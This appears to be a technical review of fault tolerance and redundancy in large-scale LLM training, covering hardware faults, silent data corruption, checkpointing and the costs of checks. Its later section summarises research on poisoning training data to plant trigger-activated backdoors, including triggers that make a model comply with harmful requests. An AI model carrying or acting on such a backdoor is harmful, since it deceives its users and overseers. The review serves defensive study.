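A hang is harder to handle than a crash because every worker in the all-reduce waits for the missing message, and the job may log nothing for 30 minutes or more. A coordinator that received each worker's message separately would immediately identify which worker's message was missing. NaN values are technically errors, but a coordinator can detect them and treat them as erasures.

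Many failures come from users' own code rather than from hardware. Wan and colleagues traced 92 hangs, illegal memory accesses and NaN values in one month of large jobs, and attributed 45 to the infrastructure and 47 to the users' code. A second worker running the same faulty code would often fail in the same way.

Failure rates also differ widely between runs. ByteDance trained a model with over 70 billion parameters on 9,600 GPUs for three months, using about as many GPU-hours as the Llama 3 run. Wan and colleagues list 155 failures in ByteDance's run, compared with 419 in Meta's Llama 3 run, though the two companies may count failures differently.

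### Slow machines and uneven work

Stragglers are common in large jobs, but slow machines are rarely the main cause. Lin and colleagues simulated ByteDance's jobs without stragglers by giving each operation the typical duration for its kind. They estimate that stragglers wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. A code that removed all of this waste would still lose more time than it saved if it doubled the length of each step.

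Faulty machines accounted for more than half of the delay in only 1.7% of the jobs that stragglers slowed by at least 10%. But that 1.7% took about three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average straggling job.

Uneven division of the model was a far more common cause of delay. Large models often run as a pipeline of stages, with a few consecutive layers on each machine, and the last stage also computes the loss. In one test with four stages of nine layers each, the last stage took about twice as long as the average stage in the forward pass. The last stage accounted for at least half of the delay in 39.3% of jobs.

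Gradient coding cannot fix the delay caused by a slow last pipeline stage. Each worker is a group of machines that together hold a complete copy of the model, and every group has the same slow stage. All the workers are equally late, so the coordinator gains nothing by leaving some of them out.

Uneven text lengths affected another 21.4% of jobs. The time attention takes grows with the square of a text's length, so by Lin and colleagues' formula, one text of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as long as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens combined. Copying does not help here either, because if s + 1 workers hold the share with the long text, all of them will be late, and the code can tolerate only s late workers.

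Codes are better suited to short, random delays, such as the pauses when a program's garbage collector frees unused memory. Lin and colleagues list these pauses among the common causes of straggling, but found that delays were steady in most affected jobs. At the 90th percentile, a step's slowdown was only 6% above its job's overall slowdown. *Holmes* (2025) describes a less regular pattern across tens of thousands of GPUs. Some steps took more than twice the normal time, and these steps wasted more training time than failures did.

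*GUARD* reports that standard health checks focus on whether a machine works correctly and often miss machines that are persistently slow.

### GPUs that miscalculate

Silent data corruption is the accidental fault that needs error correction. Two ByteDance studies published in July 2026 show where it comes from.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of live training and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster the size of Meta's would have one about every five days, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs one every 19 hours. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure.

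Each of these faults recurred on the GPU where it first appeared, seconds to days later. One GPU passed every test after a restart, but its fault returned a month later. Some faults were confined to a small part of a chip. On one GPU, the matrix circuits of a single execution unit gave wrong results, while the ordinary arithmetic circuits beside them handled the same inputs correctly.

The other study, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 23 defective GPUs. A quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, but 40% did not appear until about a year afterwards. Once a GPU started making mistakes, it usually made more of them over time. Engineers therefore can't rely on testing a machine only once.

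Whether a defective GPU makes a mistake can depend on its inputs. One of the 23 defective GPUs multiplied matrices wrongly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the calculations that had exposed the defects, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

These errors sometimes have visible effects. In one case, a GPU corrupted a count of tokens, and the program crashed later because two arrays no longer had matching sizes. For the other workers, such a crash is equivalent to an erasure, although the fault began as a wrong result. In another case, engineers ran the same job ten times from one checkpoint. The loss jumped in six runs, at different steps, and stayed smooth in the other four.

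Lei and colleagues traced their incidents to computation and memory, and none to communication. They suggest this is because networks have several layers of error checking. Those layers do not catch a gradient that a GPU miscalculates before sending, since the network then delivers the wrong gradient unchanged.

### Training on defective machines

Ma and colleagues measured how real hardware faults affect training. A cloud platform gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests, and they trained the same model on each one and on a healthy machine paired with it. A compiler fixed the order of all operations, so healthy machines all produced identical results and any difference within a pair came from a fault. They compared the two machines in each pair at three levels.

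At the first level, a single block of the model, the researchers compared the two machines' results after each attention or feed-forward block and overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones, so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines produced errors in this test. The worst computed about 2.9% of the values incorrectly in the forward pass of attention, while several computed fewer than one in a billion incorrectly. Errors tended to come in bursts, and some of the wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

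At the second level, the researchers let errors build up within a training step and restored the correct parameters only at the end. The largest error in any gradient was 5.1% of the true gradient's length. On ten of the 15 machines, the error never exceeded about 1%.

At the third level, the machines trained without any correction. The loss stayed almost identical within each pair, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly too. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most machines, however often they made errors, which suggests that an error only starts a divergence that training then amplifies. This drift is not necessarily harmful, because shuffling the training examples differently also leads to a different model.

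Fine-tuning was riskier. When a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on six sets of multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as those from healthy machines. But on one set, the loss jumped on several machines. Most of these recovered, but on one machine the jump came near the end of training, and the finished model answered no questions correctly, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy machine.

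In these tests, a faulty machine did all the work. In a job with 1,000 workers, averaging would divide its error by 1,000. An error of 5% is also small compared with the usual differences between honest workers' gradients, so a robust rule would be unlikely to detect it. An exact code would detect it if the arithmetic were reproducible.

The pretraining runs were too short to rule out worse damage later. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used defective hardware, found that the effect of a fault depends strongly on how stable training is. It reports NaN values in the training of larger models.

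### Injecting faults on purpose

Real faults are rare and hard to control, so other researchers inject faults deliberately. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications on a single GPU. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss.

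Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did the most harm. The gradient's length, normally about 2, rose as high as 10¹⁹. Most training programs limit such damage by clipping, which shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length. But if the length is infinite, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by zero, so one faulty worker in a data-parallel job could erase thousands of workers' results for that step.

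How much a model suffered depended on how often the faults occurred. The 60-million-parameter model had a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 fault-free steps.

| How often a fault occurred | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |

Altenbernd and colleagues then had the program repeat a step whenever the size of the parameter updates changed suddenly. In longer runs, with a fault about every 100 steps, the 1.3-billion-parameter model ended with a loss of 3.34 without this protection and 3.26 with it, which matched the loss of a fault-free run. The monitoring slowed training by about 1%.

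The faults were far more frequent than in most real clusters, and the researchers switched them off while repeating a step. But some of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested made a mistake in every replay, so it is safer to repeat the step on a different machine.

Xia and colleagues compared faults in different parts of a language model by flipping four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers, in 1% of the training steps. In attention, queries and keys determine how much each word draws on the others, and values carry the information it receives. Faults in the values made the loss jump, but the effect soon faded. Faults in the queries and keys barely affected the loss at the time, yet they caused the largest differences at the end of training.

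The softmax step turns the scores computed from queries and keys into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Even if a fault makes a score extremely large, the output is therefore of ordinary size, but it draws on the wrong words. The model then learns from this output as if it were correct. An engineer who monitors only the loss is likely to miss the faults that do the most lasting damage.

In the backward pass, the location of a fault mattered much less than the size of the numbers it hit. For example, the bfloat16 format stores exponents with 127 added, so a gradient entry of 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) has a stored exponent of 103, or 01100111 in binary. If a fault flips bit 4 of this exponent, counting from zero on the right, from zero to one, the stored exponent rises by 16 and the entry becomes 65,536 times as large.

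Now suppose the program multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before computing the gradients. The entry becomes 2⁻⁹, with a stored exponent of 118, or 01110110. Bit 4 is now a one, so the same fault makes the entry 65,536 times smaller. The program divides all gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the model, which leaves entries without faults unchanged and the faulty entry close to zero.

This scaling does not protect against a flip of the top exponent bit, which is zero for every number smaller than 2. In tests with 100,000 corrupted numbers at a time, scaling alone still led to infinite values. Xia and colleagues therefore also computed the queries and keys twice and watched for sudden changes in the size of other results. With all three measures, the final loss stayed within 0.001 of a fault-free run for models with 0.6 billion and about 1 billion parameters. Training slowed by 6.8% for the smaller model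 and 1.7% for the larger one.

Their method assumes that faults are brief and random, so the same mistake won't occur twice. ByteDance's recurring faults do not always fit this assumption. If a GPU miscalculates a query in the same way both times, the two results match and the check misses the error.

### How many machines fail at once?

Wan and colleagues say that machines in large jobs usually fail one at a time and that simultaneous failures are extremely rare. From past failure rates, they calculate that four spare machines are enough in 99% of cases for a job on 1,024 machines, and two for a job on 128. The number of spares needed therefore grows slowly with the size of the job. A code would need to cover only the machines that fail within the same step.

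The exception is shared equipment. Wan and colleagues' tests of how quickly a job restarts include a network switch failure that cuts off 32 machines at once. Tolerating the loss of any 32 workers would take 33 copies of each share. But if every worker is a single machine, two copies are enough for this switch failure, provided that they are always on different switches.

Silent errors also typically come from one machine at a time, but defective GPUs can accumulate until somebody finds them. At the rate Lei and colleagues observed, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would gain about one defective GPU a week. If each took a month to find, about four would be in use at any time.

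Four defective GPUs are much less dangerous than four colluding attackers. Many defective GPUs make mistakes so rarely that two will seldom err in the same step, and even then they are unlikely to produce the same wrong gradient. If wrong gradients never match, the coordinator can accept any gradient that two workers agree on. Correcting s errors then takes s + 2 copies instead of 2s + 1, so five errors take seven copies instead of 11. For a single error, both formulas give three copies.

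Recurring faults also give the coordinator a chance to identify the faulty machine and remove it, but random checks may take a long time to find it. If a GPU makes a mistake in one step out of 10,000, a coordinator that checks 5% of steps will catch one mistake every 200,000 steps on average.

### What the counts miss

The number of silent faults a company reports depends on how thoroughly it checks for them. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents but would have found three if they had counted only visible failures. Meta's six cases are therefore probably an undercount, but applying ByteDance's ratio would not reliably correct the figure, because the hardware and the checks were different.

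Lei and colleagues' count is also incomplete. Other tests revealed another faulty GPU, whose error was outside the operations they monitored. To save time, they ran some checks on only a sample of the calculations.

Offline tests miss even more. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests found only two of eight machines that Lei and colleagues knew were faulty. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs.

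Investigators may find that faults always recur partly because they usually confirm a fault by trying to reproduce it, and a one-off error, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, can't be reproduced. Lei and colleagues also received six warnings in a month from one GPU, but no offline test could reproduce the suspected fault.

Measurement can make the faults less frequent. Two GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied made fewer mistakes when the program recorded intermediate results, perhaps because the recording changed the timing of the calculations. One machine that Ma and colleagues studied rarely erred when they compared results after every block, but its gradients were wrong in every step when they compared them only once per step. They think the frequent comparisons reduced the faults by keeping the chips less busy.

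## What redundancy do large training systems use, and at what cost?

An error-correcting decoder has to compare the workers' messages, but large training runs add the messages up before any machine has seen them all separately. *CHECKMATE* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common method, a ring all-reduce. Each worker splits its gradient into chunks. Each chunk travels round a ring of workers, and every worker adds its own values to it. A second lap delivers the finished sums to all the workers.

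If the first worker's value for some parameter is 2 and the second's is 5, the third worker receives 7 and can't tell whether that is 2 + 5 or 9 − 2. One corrupted gradient therefore reaches every worker, and workers can't tell from the sum which machine it came from, as Wan and colleagues point out. Many runs also split the parameters, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs to save memory, so no single machine holds even the complete sum.

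### A decoder for 405 billion parameters

If the 16,384 GPUs of Meta's largest Llama 3 run are treated as 128 workers, each a group of 128 GPUs that together hold one copy of the model, every worker would send a central decoder a gradient for 405 billion parameters. In 16-bit numbers, each gradient takes up 810 gigabytes, so the decoder would receive 104 terabytes in every step. Over one 400-gigabit-per-second connection, that would take 35 minutes, while Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that a whole training step took 4.58 seconds. A decoder like DRACO's would also have to keep every message until it had located the faulty ones, which would fill the memory of about 1,300 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

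The GPUs can also share the decoding instead of leaving it to one machine. Each GPU holds 1/128 of its worker's gradient, or 6.3 gigabytes. The 128 GPUs that hold the same part in different workers can divide it into 128 pieces of 49 megabytes. Each GPU then collects all 128 versions of one piece, decodes them and sends the result to the others. This moves no more data than an ordinary all-reduce, but it sends data between all pairs of these GPUs instead of between neighbours. Each GPU needs at most 6.3 gigabytes of extra memory. The harder problem is that every GPU must now be trusted to decode correctly, because a faulty one can corrupt its piece of the gradient for every worker.

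Repetition codes can avoid the problem more simply if honest gradients match bit for bit. The workers in a team compare hashes of their gradients before the all-reduce, and one worker from the majority then adds its gradient to the sum. This should be enough for most accidental faults, but a dishonest worker could publish the correct hash and then add a different gradient.

### Spare shards without a decoder

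Crashes don't require a decoder, because the system can find out which workers are missing. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on this. Of the methods designed for very large runs, it is the closest to gradient coding. Each worker has an ordered list of shares, which the paper calls shards. With seven workers and three copies of each shard, the lists could be as follows.

| Worker | First shard | Second shard | Third shard |
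|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

Any two shards have only one worker in common, so a few crashes are unlikely to remove every copy of a shard.

While all seven workers are running, each computes only its first shard, and the all-reduce starts straight away. The copies add no computation at this stage.

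If worker 1 crashes, the next all-reduce fails, which reveals the crash. Worker 5 or worker 7 then computes shard 1 so the step can finish. Six workers computing one shard each cannot cover all seven shards, so from the next step on, every worker computes two. Without worker 1, the first two columns still contain all seven shards.

If worker 7 crashes too, only worker 5 still has shard 1, which is third in its order. Worker 5 swaps its second and third shards, so two rounds are again enough. If worker 5 also crashes, no copy of shard 1 remains and the job restarts from a checkpoint.

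In a larger system, an algorithm finds the new order by matching shards to slots. Each surviving worker has one slot for every shard it will compute in a step, and a shard may go into any slot of a worker that holds it. The algorithm first tries to place every shard using the current number of slots per worker, and adds more slots if necessary. A second algorithm then picks the placement that moves the fewest shards.

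The all-reduce adds up the same partial gradients as before the crash, so the full gradient is unchanged. Tandon and colleagues chose their coefficients so that workers could send messages without knowing who was late. SPARe needs a round of coordination, but only once per crash instead of once per step.

### How far the spare shards go

If k of N workers have crashed, each survivor has to compute at least N/(N − k) shards, rounded up. This minimum is 2 from the first crash until more than half of the workers are gone. Lee and colleagues calculate an average of 2 to 2.8 shards per step even with 20 copies, whereas plain replication would make every worker compute 20.

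The number of random crashes that a system can survive grows quickly with the number of copies, r. After k random crashes, a given shard has lost all r copies with probability about (k/N)ʳ, so the expected number of lost shards reaches one when k is about N^(1 − 1/r). For N = 600 workers, a more exact formula gives an average of about 22 crashes before a restart with two copies, 64 with three and 426 with 20. An exact code with three copies guarantees recovery from only two crashes, because its guarantee covers the worst case.

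Lee and colleagues simulated a cluster of 600,000 GPUs training a model with 10 trillion parameters. They assumed a failure every five minutes, scaled up from the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, and an hour to restart the whole job. With checkpoints alone, the job barely progressed. The table gives training time as a multiple of the time without failures, using the best number of copies for each method.

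| Workers | Replication | SPARe | Copies in SPARe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.07 | 2.92 | 9 |
| 600 | 4.27 | 2.49 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 2.34 | 9 |

SPARe thus takes 40 to 52% less time than replication. With only two copies it was slower than replication.

The simulation leaves out the option of continuing without the lost shard, which would take the least computation. Losing one of 600 workers raises the typical error of the gradient by less than 0.1%, and SPARe doubles every worker's computation to avoid that increase. Exact recovery becomes more attractive when hundreds of workers are gone, but by then most operators would want to replace the machines.

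The advantage also depends on very slow restarts. After one crash, a SPARe job runs at about half speed until the next restart. If a restart takes ten minutes, a job that restarts immediately catches up with one that continues at half speed within 20 minutes, so restarting would usually be better on a cluster with one failure every three hours.

SPARe protects only against fail-stop failures, in which a machine visibly stops working. Its matching depends on which workers are running, not on what they send. Before the first crash, each shard has only one result, and afterwards the system uses duplicates to fill gaps without comparing them. A worker that miscalculates therefore corrupts the sum just as it would without copies.

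### Saving the state instead of repeating the work

Most large runs deal with crashes by saving checkpoints. Frequent checkpoints interrupt training more often, while rare ones mean that more work has to be repeated after a crash. If each checkpoint stalls training for w seconds, one is saved every T seconds and failures occur every F seconds on average, the fraction of time wasted is

w/T + T/(2F),

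because a crash destroys half an interval's work on average. The best interval is √(2wF).

For the Llama 3 run, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that each checkpoint stalls training for 1.2 seconds, and failures came about three hours apart. The best interval between checkpoints is then about 160 seconds, or 35 steps, which wastes 1.5% of the run, or over 300,000 GPU-hours. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the waste would be 8%, or about 1.7 million GPU-hours.

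*CHECKMATE* describes a way to save the model at every step without stalling the GPUs. In the second pass of an all-reduce, the finished sums are already travelling through the network, so the switches send an extra copy to a group of servers with ordinary processors, which apply the same update to their own copy of the model. For the Llama 3 run, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that 128 such servers would cut the waste to 4,367 GPU-hours. Their prototype, with 12 training machines and four servers, trained as fast as a system that never saved the model.

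This approach copies the result of the computation without repeating the computation, so if a GPU miscalculates, the servers apply the wrong update too. The prototype was designed for plain all-reduce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues leave full support for sharded training to future work.

ByteDance's ByteRobust saves a checkpoint at every step too, but keeps it in the memory and on the disks of the training machines. Each machine also stores a backup for a machine in a different part of the job, so losing a whole pipeline does not destroy both copies. Wan and colleagues report an overhead below 0.9%.

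Once checkpoints are that frequent, restarting a job uses more GPU time than redoing lost work. Wan and colleagues found that restarts often took over ten minutes at a scale of 10,000 GPUs. At ten minutes each, restarts after the 419 failures in the Llama 3 run would use 1.1 million GPU-hours. ByteRobust therefore keeps a few tested machines on standby, which made recovery up to 10.9 times as fast in tests on 16,384 GPUs.

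Over three months on 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust kept the job doing useful work 97% of the time. On such a cluster, a code for crashed workers could save at most the remaining 3% of the time, but computing every share twice would double the work.

### Recovery on the same machines

Many crashes leave the hardware working. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites ByteDance's finding that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in large jobs, and a study of a 256-GPU system where it resolved 73%. The paper's system keeps the model in memory that survives a crash of the training program, and has a second copy of the program ready to take over.

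Leto uses an erasure code for stored data instead of gradients. A memory fault can make parts of the saved model unreadable, so the system computes parity data in advance and keeps it in the host computer's memory. With a Reed–Solomon code, a classical code for missing data, 16 parity pages can restore any 16 lost pages in a block of 1,024, which adds 1.6% to storage. Gradient coding would need 17 copies to tolerate any 16 missing workers, because the workers have to compute whatever they encode.

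On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, with a failure every ten minutes, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing systems that Kim and colleagues tested. It increased the share of time spent on useful work by up to 13.7 percentage points. Leto still relies on ordinary checkpoints when hardware fails.

### Copies of pipeline stages

Redundancy is more attractive when training on cheap rented machines, which can become unavailable at any moment. In the Bamboo system, each machine in a pipeline also stores the next machine's layers and repeats its forward pass, so it can take over immediately. Gensyn, which developed a competing method, objects in its article *CheckFree* that this doubles the memory each machine needs for its layers.

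The competing method keeps no copies. If a machine fails, its replacement starts with a weighted average of the parameters of the stages before and after it. The stage with the larger recent gradient gets more weight because it probably needs more training. A variant, CheckFree+, also covers the first and last stages, which have only one neighbour. It runs the first two stages in swapped order on half of the training data, and does the same with the last two, so that each stage learns to perform its neighbour's function.

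*All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) compared these methods on a 500-million-parameter language model, simulating the network delays between five cloud locations. The table shows how many hours each method took to reach the same loss, for different hourly chances of losing a given stage.

| Method | Seconds per step | 5% | 10% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 91–92 | 558 | 622 | 634 |
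| Redundant stages | 151 | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| CheckFree+ | 91–92 | 355 | 368 | 461 |

Redundant stages made every step 65% longer but were the fastest method at the highest failure rate. They also reproduce the result of a run without failures, while averaging damages the model a little each time. After 30,000 steps at the 16% rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity of 17.07 with CheckFree+ and 16.07 without failures. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

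The checkpoints in this comparison were about two and a half hours apart, so each failure destroyed more than an hour of work on average. A system that saved the model at every step would have done far better. The failure rates were also deliberately extreme, and Blagoev and colleagues expect much lower ones in practice.

### Finding the GPU that miscalculates

A checkpoint is little help against a silent fault until someone notices it. ByteRobust reacts when the loss or gradient norm jumps to five times its usual value, or when NaN values appear. It first runs standard hardware tests, then restarts the job, then undoes recent code changes. If training still fails, it searches for the faulty machine by replaying a smaller version of the job on groups of machines.

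Suppose 24 machines are numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines and replays the job in each group. If the fault appears in the fourth group, the faulty machine is one of 12 to 15. ByteRobust then regroups all the machines by their remainder after division by 6. If the fault now appears in the group with remainder 1, the faulty machine is 13, the only one of those four with that remainder.

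Two replays are enough only if a single machine is faulty and its fault appears in both. Some defective GPUs produce errors far too rarely to appear in both replays. In 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of failures required this search.

Waiting for visible symptoms would also have missed most of the incidents Lei and colleagues found. Factory tests can't rule out such faults either, because the heavy load of training can trigger defects that those tests miss (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026). Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, therefore checks calculations during training.

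To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recompute them in the backward pass. If the arithmetic is deterministic, both computations should give the same bits. AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second. The program would have done both computations anyway, so this redundancy adds almost no overhead. The comparison exposed 12 of the 18 incidents.

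AEGIS also uses checksums, including a new one for attention. In the backward pass, the program multiplies a vector of gradients by the attention weights. The weights for each word add up to 1, so the multiplication redistributes the gradients without changing their total. For example, if the gradients for two words are 3 and 5, and their weights are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3), the results are

0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1 and 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.9,

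which add up to 8, just as 3 and 5 do. A different total means that something went wrong in this multiplication or in the calculation of the weights.

Rounding makes such totals inexact, so AEGIS takes them from the 32-bit numbers inside the chip before rounding the results to 16 bits. In tests with injected errors, checksums taken after rounding could reliably detect only errors about 10,000 times as large as those detectable before rounding. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation while the GPU waits for other pipeline stages, and reports a fault only if the results differ.

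Applying all checks slowed training by at most 2.6%. In production, ByteDance checked only a sample of the checksums, which lowered the overhead to 0.86%. The checks had a lasting benefit because the faults kept recurring on the same GPUs. Engineers found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, after they had removed the worst machines.

### Doing everything twice

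AEGIS leaves some operations unchecked, but *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs every operation twice and compares the results. This slowed training by only 3 to 14% on up to 32 GPUs. Like AEGIS, SpareTrain treats the recomputation in the backward pass as a second run of the forward pass. It runs the remaining duplicates when the GPUs would otherwise be idle.

The saving depends on how the run was set up. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that Meta did not recompute intermediate results in the Llama 3 run. A forward pass is about a third of the computation in a step, so recomputation would have made each step up to a third longer.

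The second computation normally runs on the same GPU, so neither system would detect a fault that produced the same wrong answer twice. Lei and colleagues give some reason to think this is uncommon. All the faults they observed were erratic, and one GPU that multiplied matrices wrongly did so about twice in a billion attempts. Running the second computation on another GPU would be safer, but it couldn't use the recomputation that adds no extra work.

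Neither method protects the all-reduce. An error there can leave workers with different sums, so their copies of the model diverge even though every worker computed its gradient correctly. PAFT, a 2025 system by Tang and colleagues that Xia and colleagues cite, addresses such errors. They may be rare, since ByteDance traced none of its 18 incidents to communication.

### Three copies or a rerun?

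The Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or 21.2 million GPU-hours. Computing every gradient three times and taking a majority vote would add 42.5 million GPU-hours, enough to train two more models of the same size. At the cloud price of $11.06 per GPU-hour that Bhardwaj and colleagues use, the extra computation would cost $470 million.

The alternative is to detect a fault, replace the GPU and rerun the step. Its cost depends on four assumptions:

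- Silent faults occur at the rate that Lei and colleagues observed, which gives 11 in this run. Meta reported six.
- The system notices each fault within the step and has a checkpoint from just before it.
- Replacing the GPU stops the entire cluster for 15 minutes, which takes 4,096 GPU-hours. Rerunning the step takes another 21.
- The overheads measured elsewhere also apply to this run.

The 11 recoveries then take about 45,000 GPU-hours. The totals below include them, except for three copies, where training can continue after a fault.

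| Protection | Extra GPU-hours | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies and a majority vote | 42.5 million | 200% |
| Two copies on different GPUs, rerun after a mismatch | 21.3 million | 100% |
| SpareTrain | 0.7–3.0 million | 3–14% |
| AEGIS with all checks | 0.6 million | 2.8% |
| AEGIS with sampled checks | 0.23 million | 1.1% |

AEGIS with sampled checks adds about 1/186 as much compute as running three copies. The fourth assumption understates the overhead of SpareTrain and AEGIS, because the Llama 3 run would first have needed recomputation turned on. That could add another 7 million GPU-hours, although AEGIS could use only its checksums, with weaker coverage.

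Neither late detection nor a much higher fault rate would change the ranking. If every fault went unnoticed for a day and the team had to repeat that day's training, the 11 faults would waste 4.3 million GPU-hours, a tenth of what three copies would add. With prompt detection, three copies would use fewer GPU-hours only above about 10,000 faults in the run, or one for every eight minutes of useful training.

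The comparison assumes that the checks catch the faults that matter. In one test, AEGIS detected the faults on all eight machines, but ByteDance already knew those machines were faulty, so the test does not show how many other faulty machines it misses. A majority vote would correct any fault confined to one copy, including kinds nobody has thought to check for.

The low figures also apply only to machines whose owner wants the checks to work, because AEGIS and SpareTrain run on the same GPUs they check. A project open to strangers would still need to repeat some of each participant's work on other participants' machines.

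## Which harms can no number of copies prevent?

Repeating a computation on another machine can show whether a worker did its assigned work, but not whether the assignment was sound or whether both machines have the same defect. Some harmful updates therefore pass any vote, however many workers take part.

### Poisoned data

Suppose somebody has planted a harmful document in the training data, and three honest workers compute its gradient. All three return the same vector, so the vote is unanimous, as it would be with 201 honest workers. Exact recovery reproduces a fault-free run on the given data, including whatever that run would have learned from the harmful document.

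A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to make a language model misbehave on cue. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models trained on 250 of them wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish, but the attack failed with 100. Larger models needed no more poisoned documents than smaller ones, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

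Other triggers can do more harm than those that make a model produce gibberish. In the same study, poisoned fine-tuning data made a model comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that hidden behaviours planted in 0.1% of pretraining tokens survived three later stages of training on clean data.

Robust aggregation would probably do little better against poison scattered through a shuffled dataset. In a run with 100 workers that each process 40,000 tokens per step, a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average in the study, would make up about 4% of one worker's share, so that worker's gradient may still look ordinary. The coordinate-wise median limits large outliers but lets small shifts through. If all 100 values for a parameter moved by δ, the median would move by δ. By symmetry, if one randomly chosen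 value moves by a δ that is small compared with the noise, the median moves by about δ/100 on average, just as the mean does. The poison also reaches most of the workers, since about 92 of the 100 would process at least one of the 250 documents during the run if the documents land at random.

Robust rules help more when the poison is confined to a few workers' own datasets. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) compares workers that compute honestly on bad data with Byzantine workers. It measures how much replacing one honest training example can change the trained model's loss, which limits how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. For convex problems with f bad workers among n, poisoned data adds a term to this change proportional to f/(n − f). Byzantine workers can add one that grows like √(f/(n − 2f))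 once they make up at least a third of the total. With 100 workers, raising f from 40 to 49 increases the first expression from 0.67 to 0.96 and the second from 1.4 to 4.9. Making workers compute correctly therefore helps even when nobody can inspect their data.

In some cases the plain average is safer than a robust rule. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied workers that follow the protocol but have mislabelled examples, such as spam marked as legitimate email. False labels can distort a gradient only by a limited amount. Suppose four honest workers send 0, 0, 6 and 10, which average 4, and a worker with false labels sends 0. The average of all five is 3.2, while the median is 0. Peng and colleagues proved that the average has the better error bound when honest workers' data differ enough. An exact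 code recovers the plain average, so it would share this advantage, but in this example its result would still be 0.8 below the honest average.

### Faults that hit every copy

A software bug can make all the copies wrong in the same way. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely case from Prime Intellect, a company that trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with volunteers' help. In the company's tests, torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that translates a model's code into faster GPU programs, made training collapse at a late stage, whatever the model's size. The team suspected a single faulty GPU program and turned the feature off. If several workers had run that program on the same examples, their wrong results could have matched. A design flaw in a chip would have the same effect on workers that all use that chip.

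Even a weak link between the copies' faults can undo most of the benefit of voting. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p = 0.001. If the faults are independent, at least two of three copies are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million. Now suppose that, with probability ρ, all the copies share one outcome, right or wrong, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two copies is then exactly ρ, and a three-way vote fails with probability

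ρp + (1 − ρ)(3p² − 2p³).

| Correlation ρ | Failures per million votes, three copies | Failures per million votes, five copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 103 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 more than quadruples the failure rate for three copies. Adding copies can't bring the rate below ρp, which is 10 per million in that row.

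Shared faults are also harder to notice. Two independent faults usually produce different wrong vectors, so the coordinator finds no majority and can repeat the step. A shared bug can produce identical wrong vectors, which the coordinator accepts as the majority result. Robust aggregation fails here too, because the faulty workers are not a minority.

The usual remedy is to vary the copies, for example by running them on different chips with independently written software. But then honest copies round differently and no longer match bit for bit. A library that makes all chips round alike solves that problem, and using different chips still guards against a flaw in one chip design, but a bug in the library would affect every copy.

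### One owner, many workers

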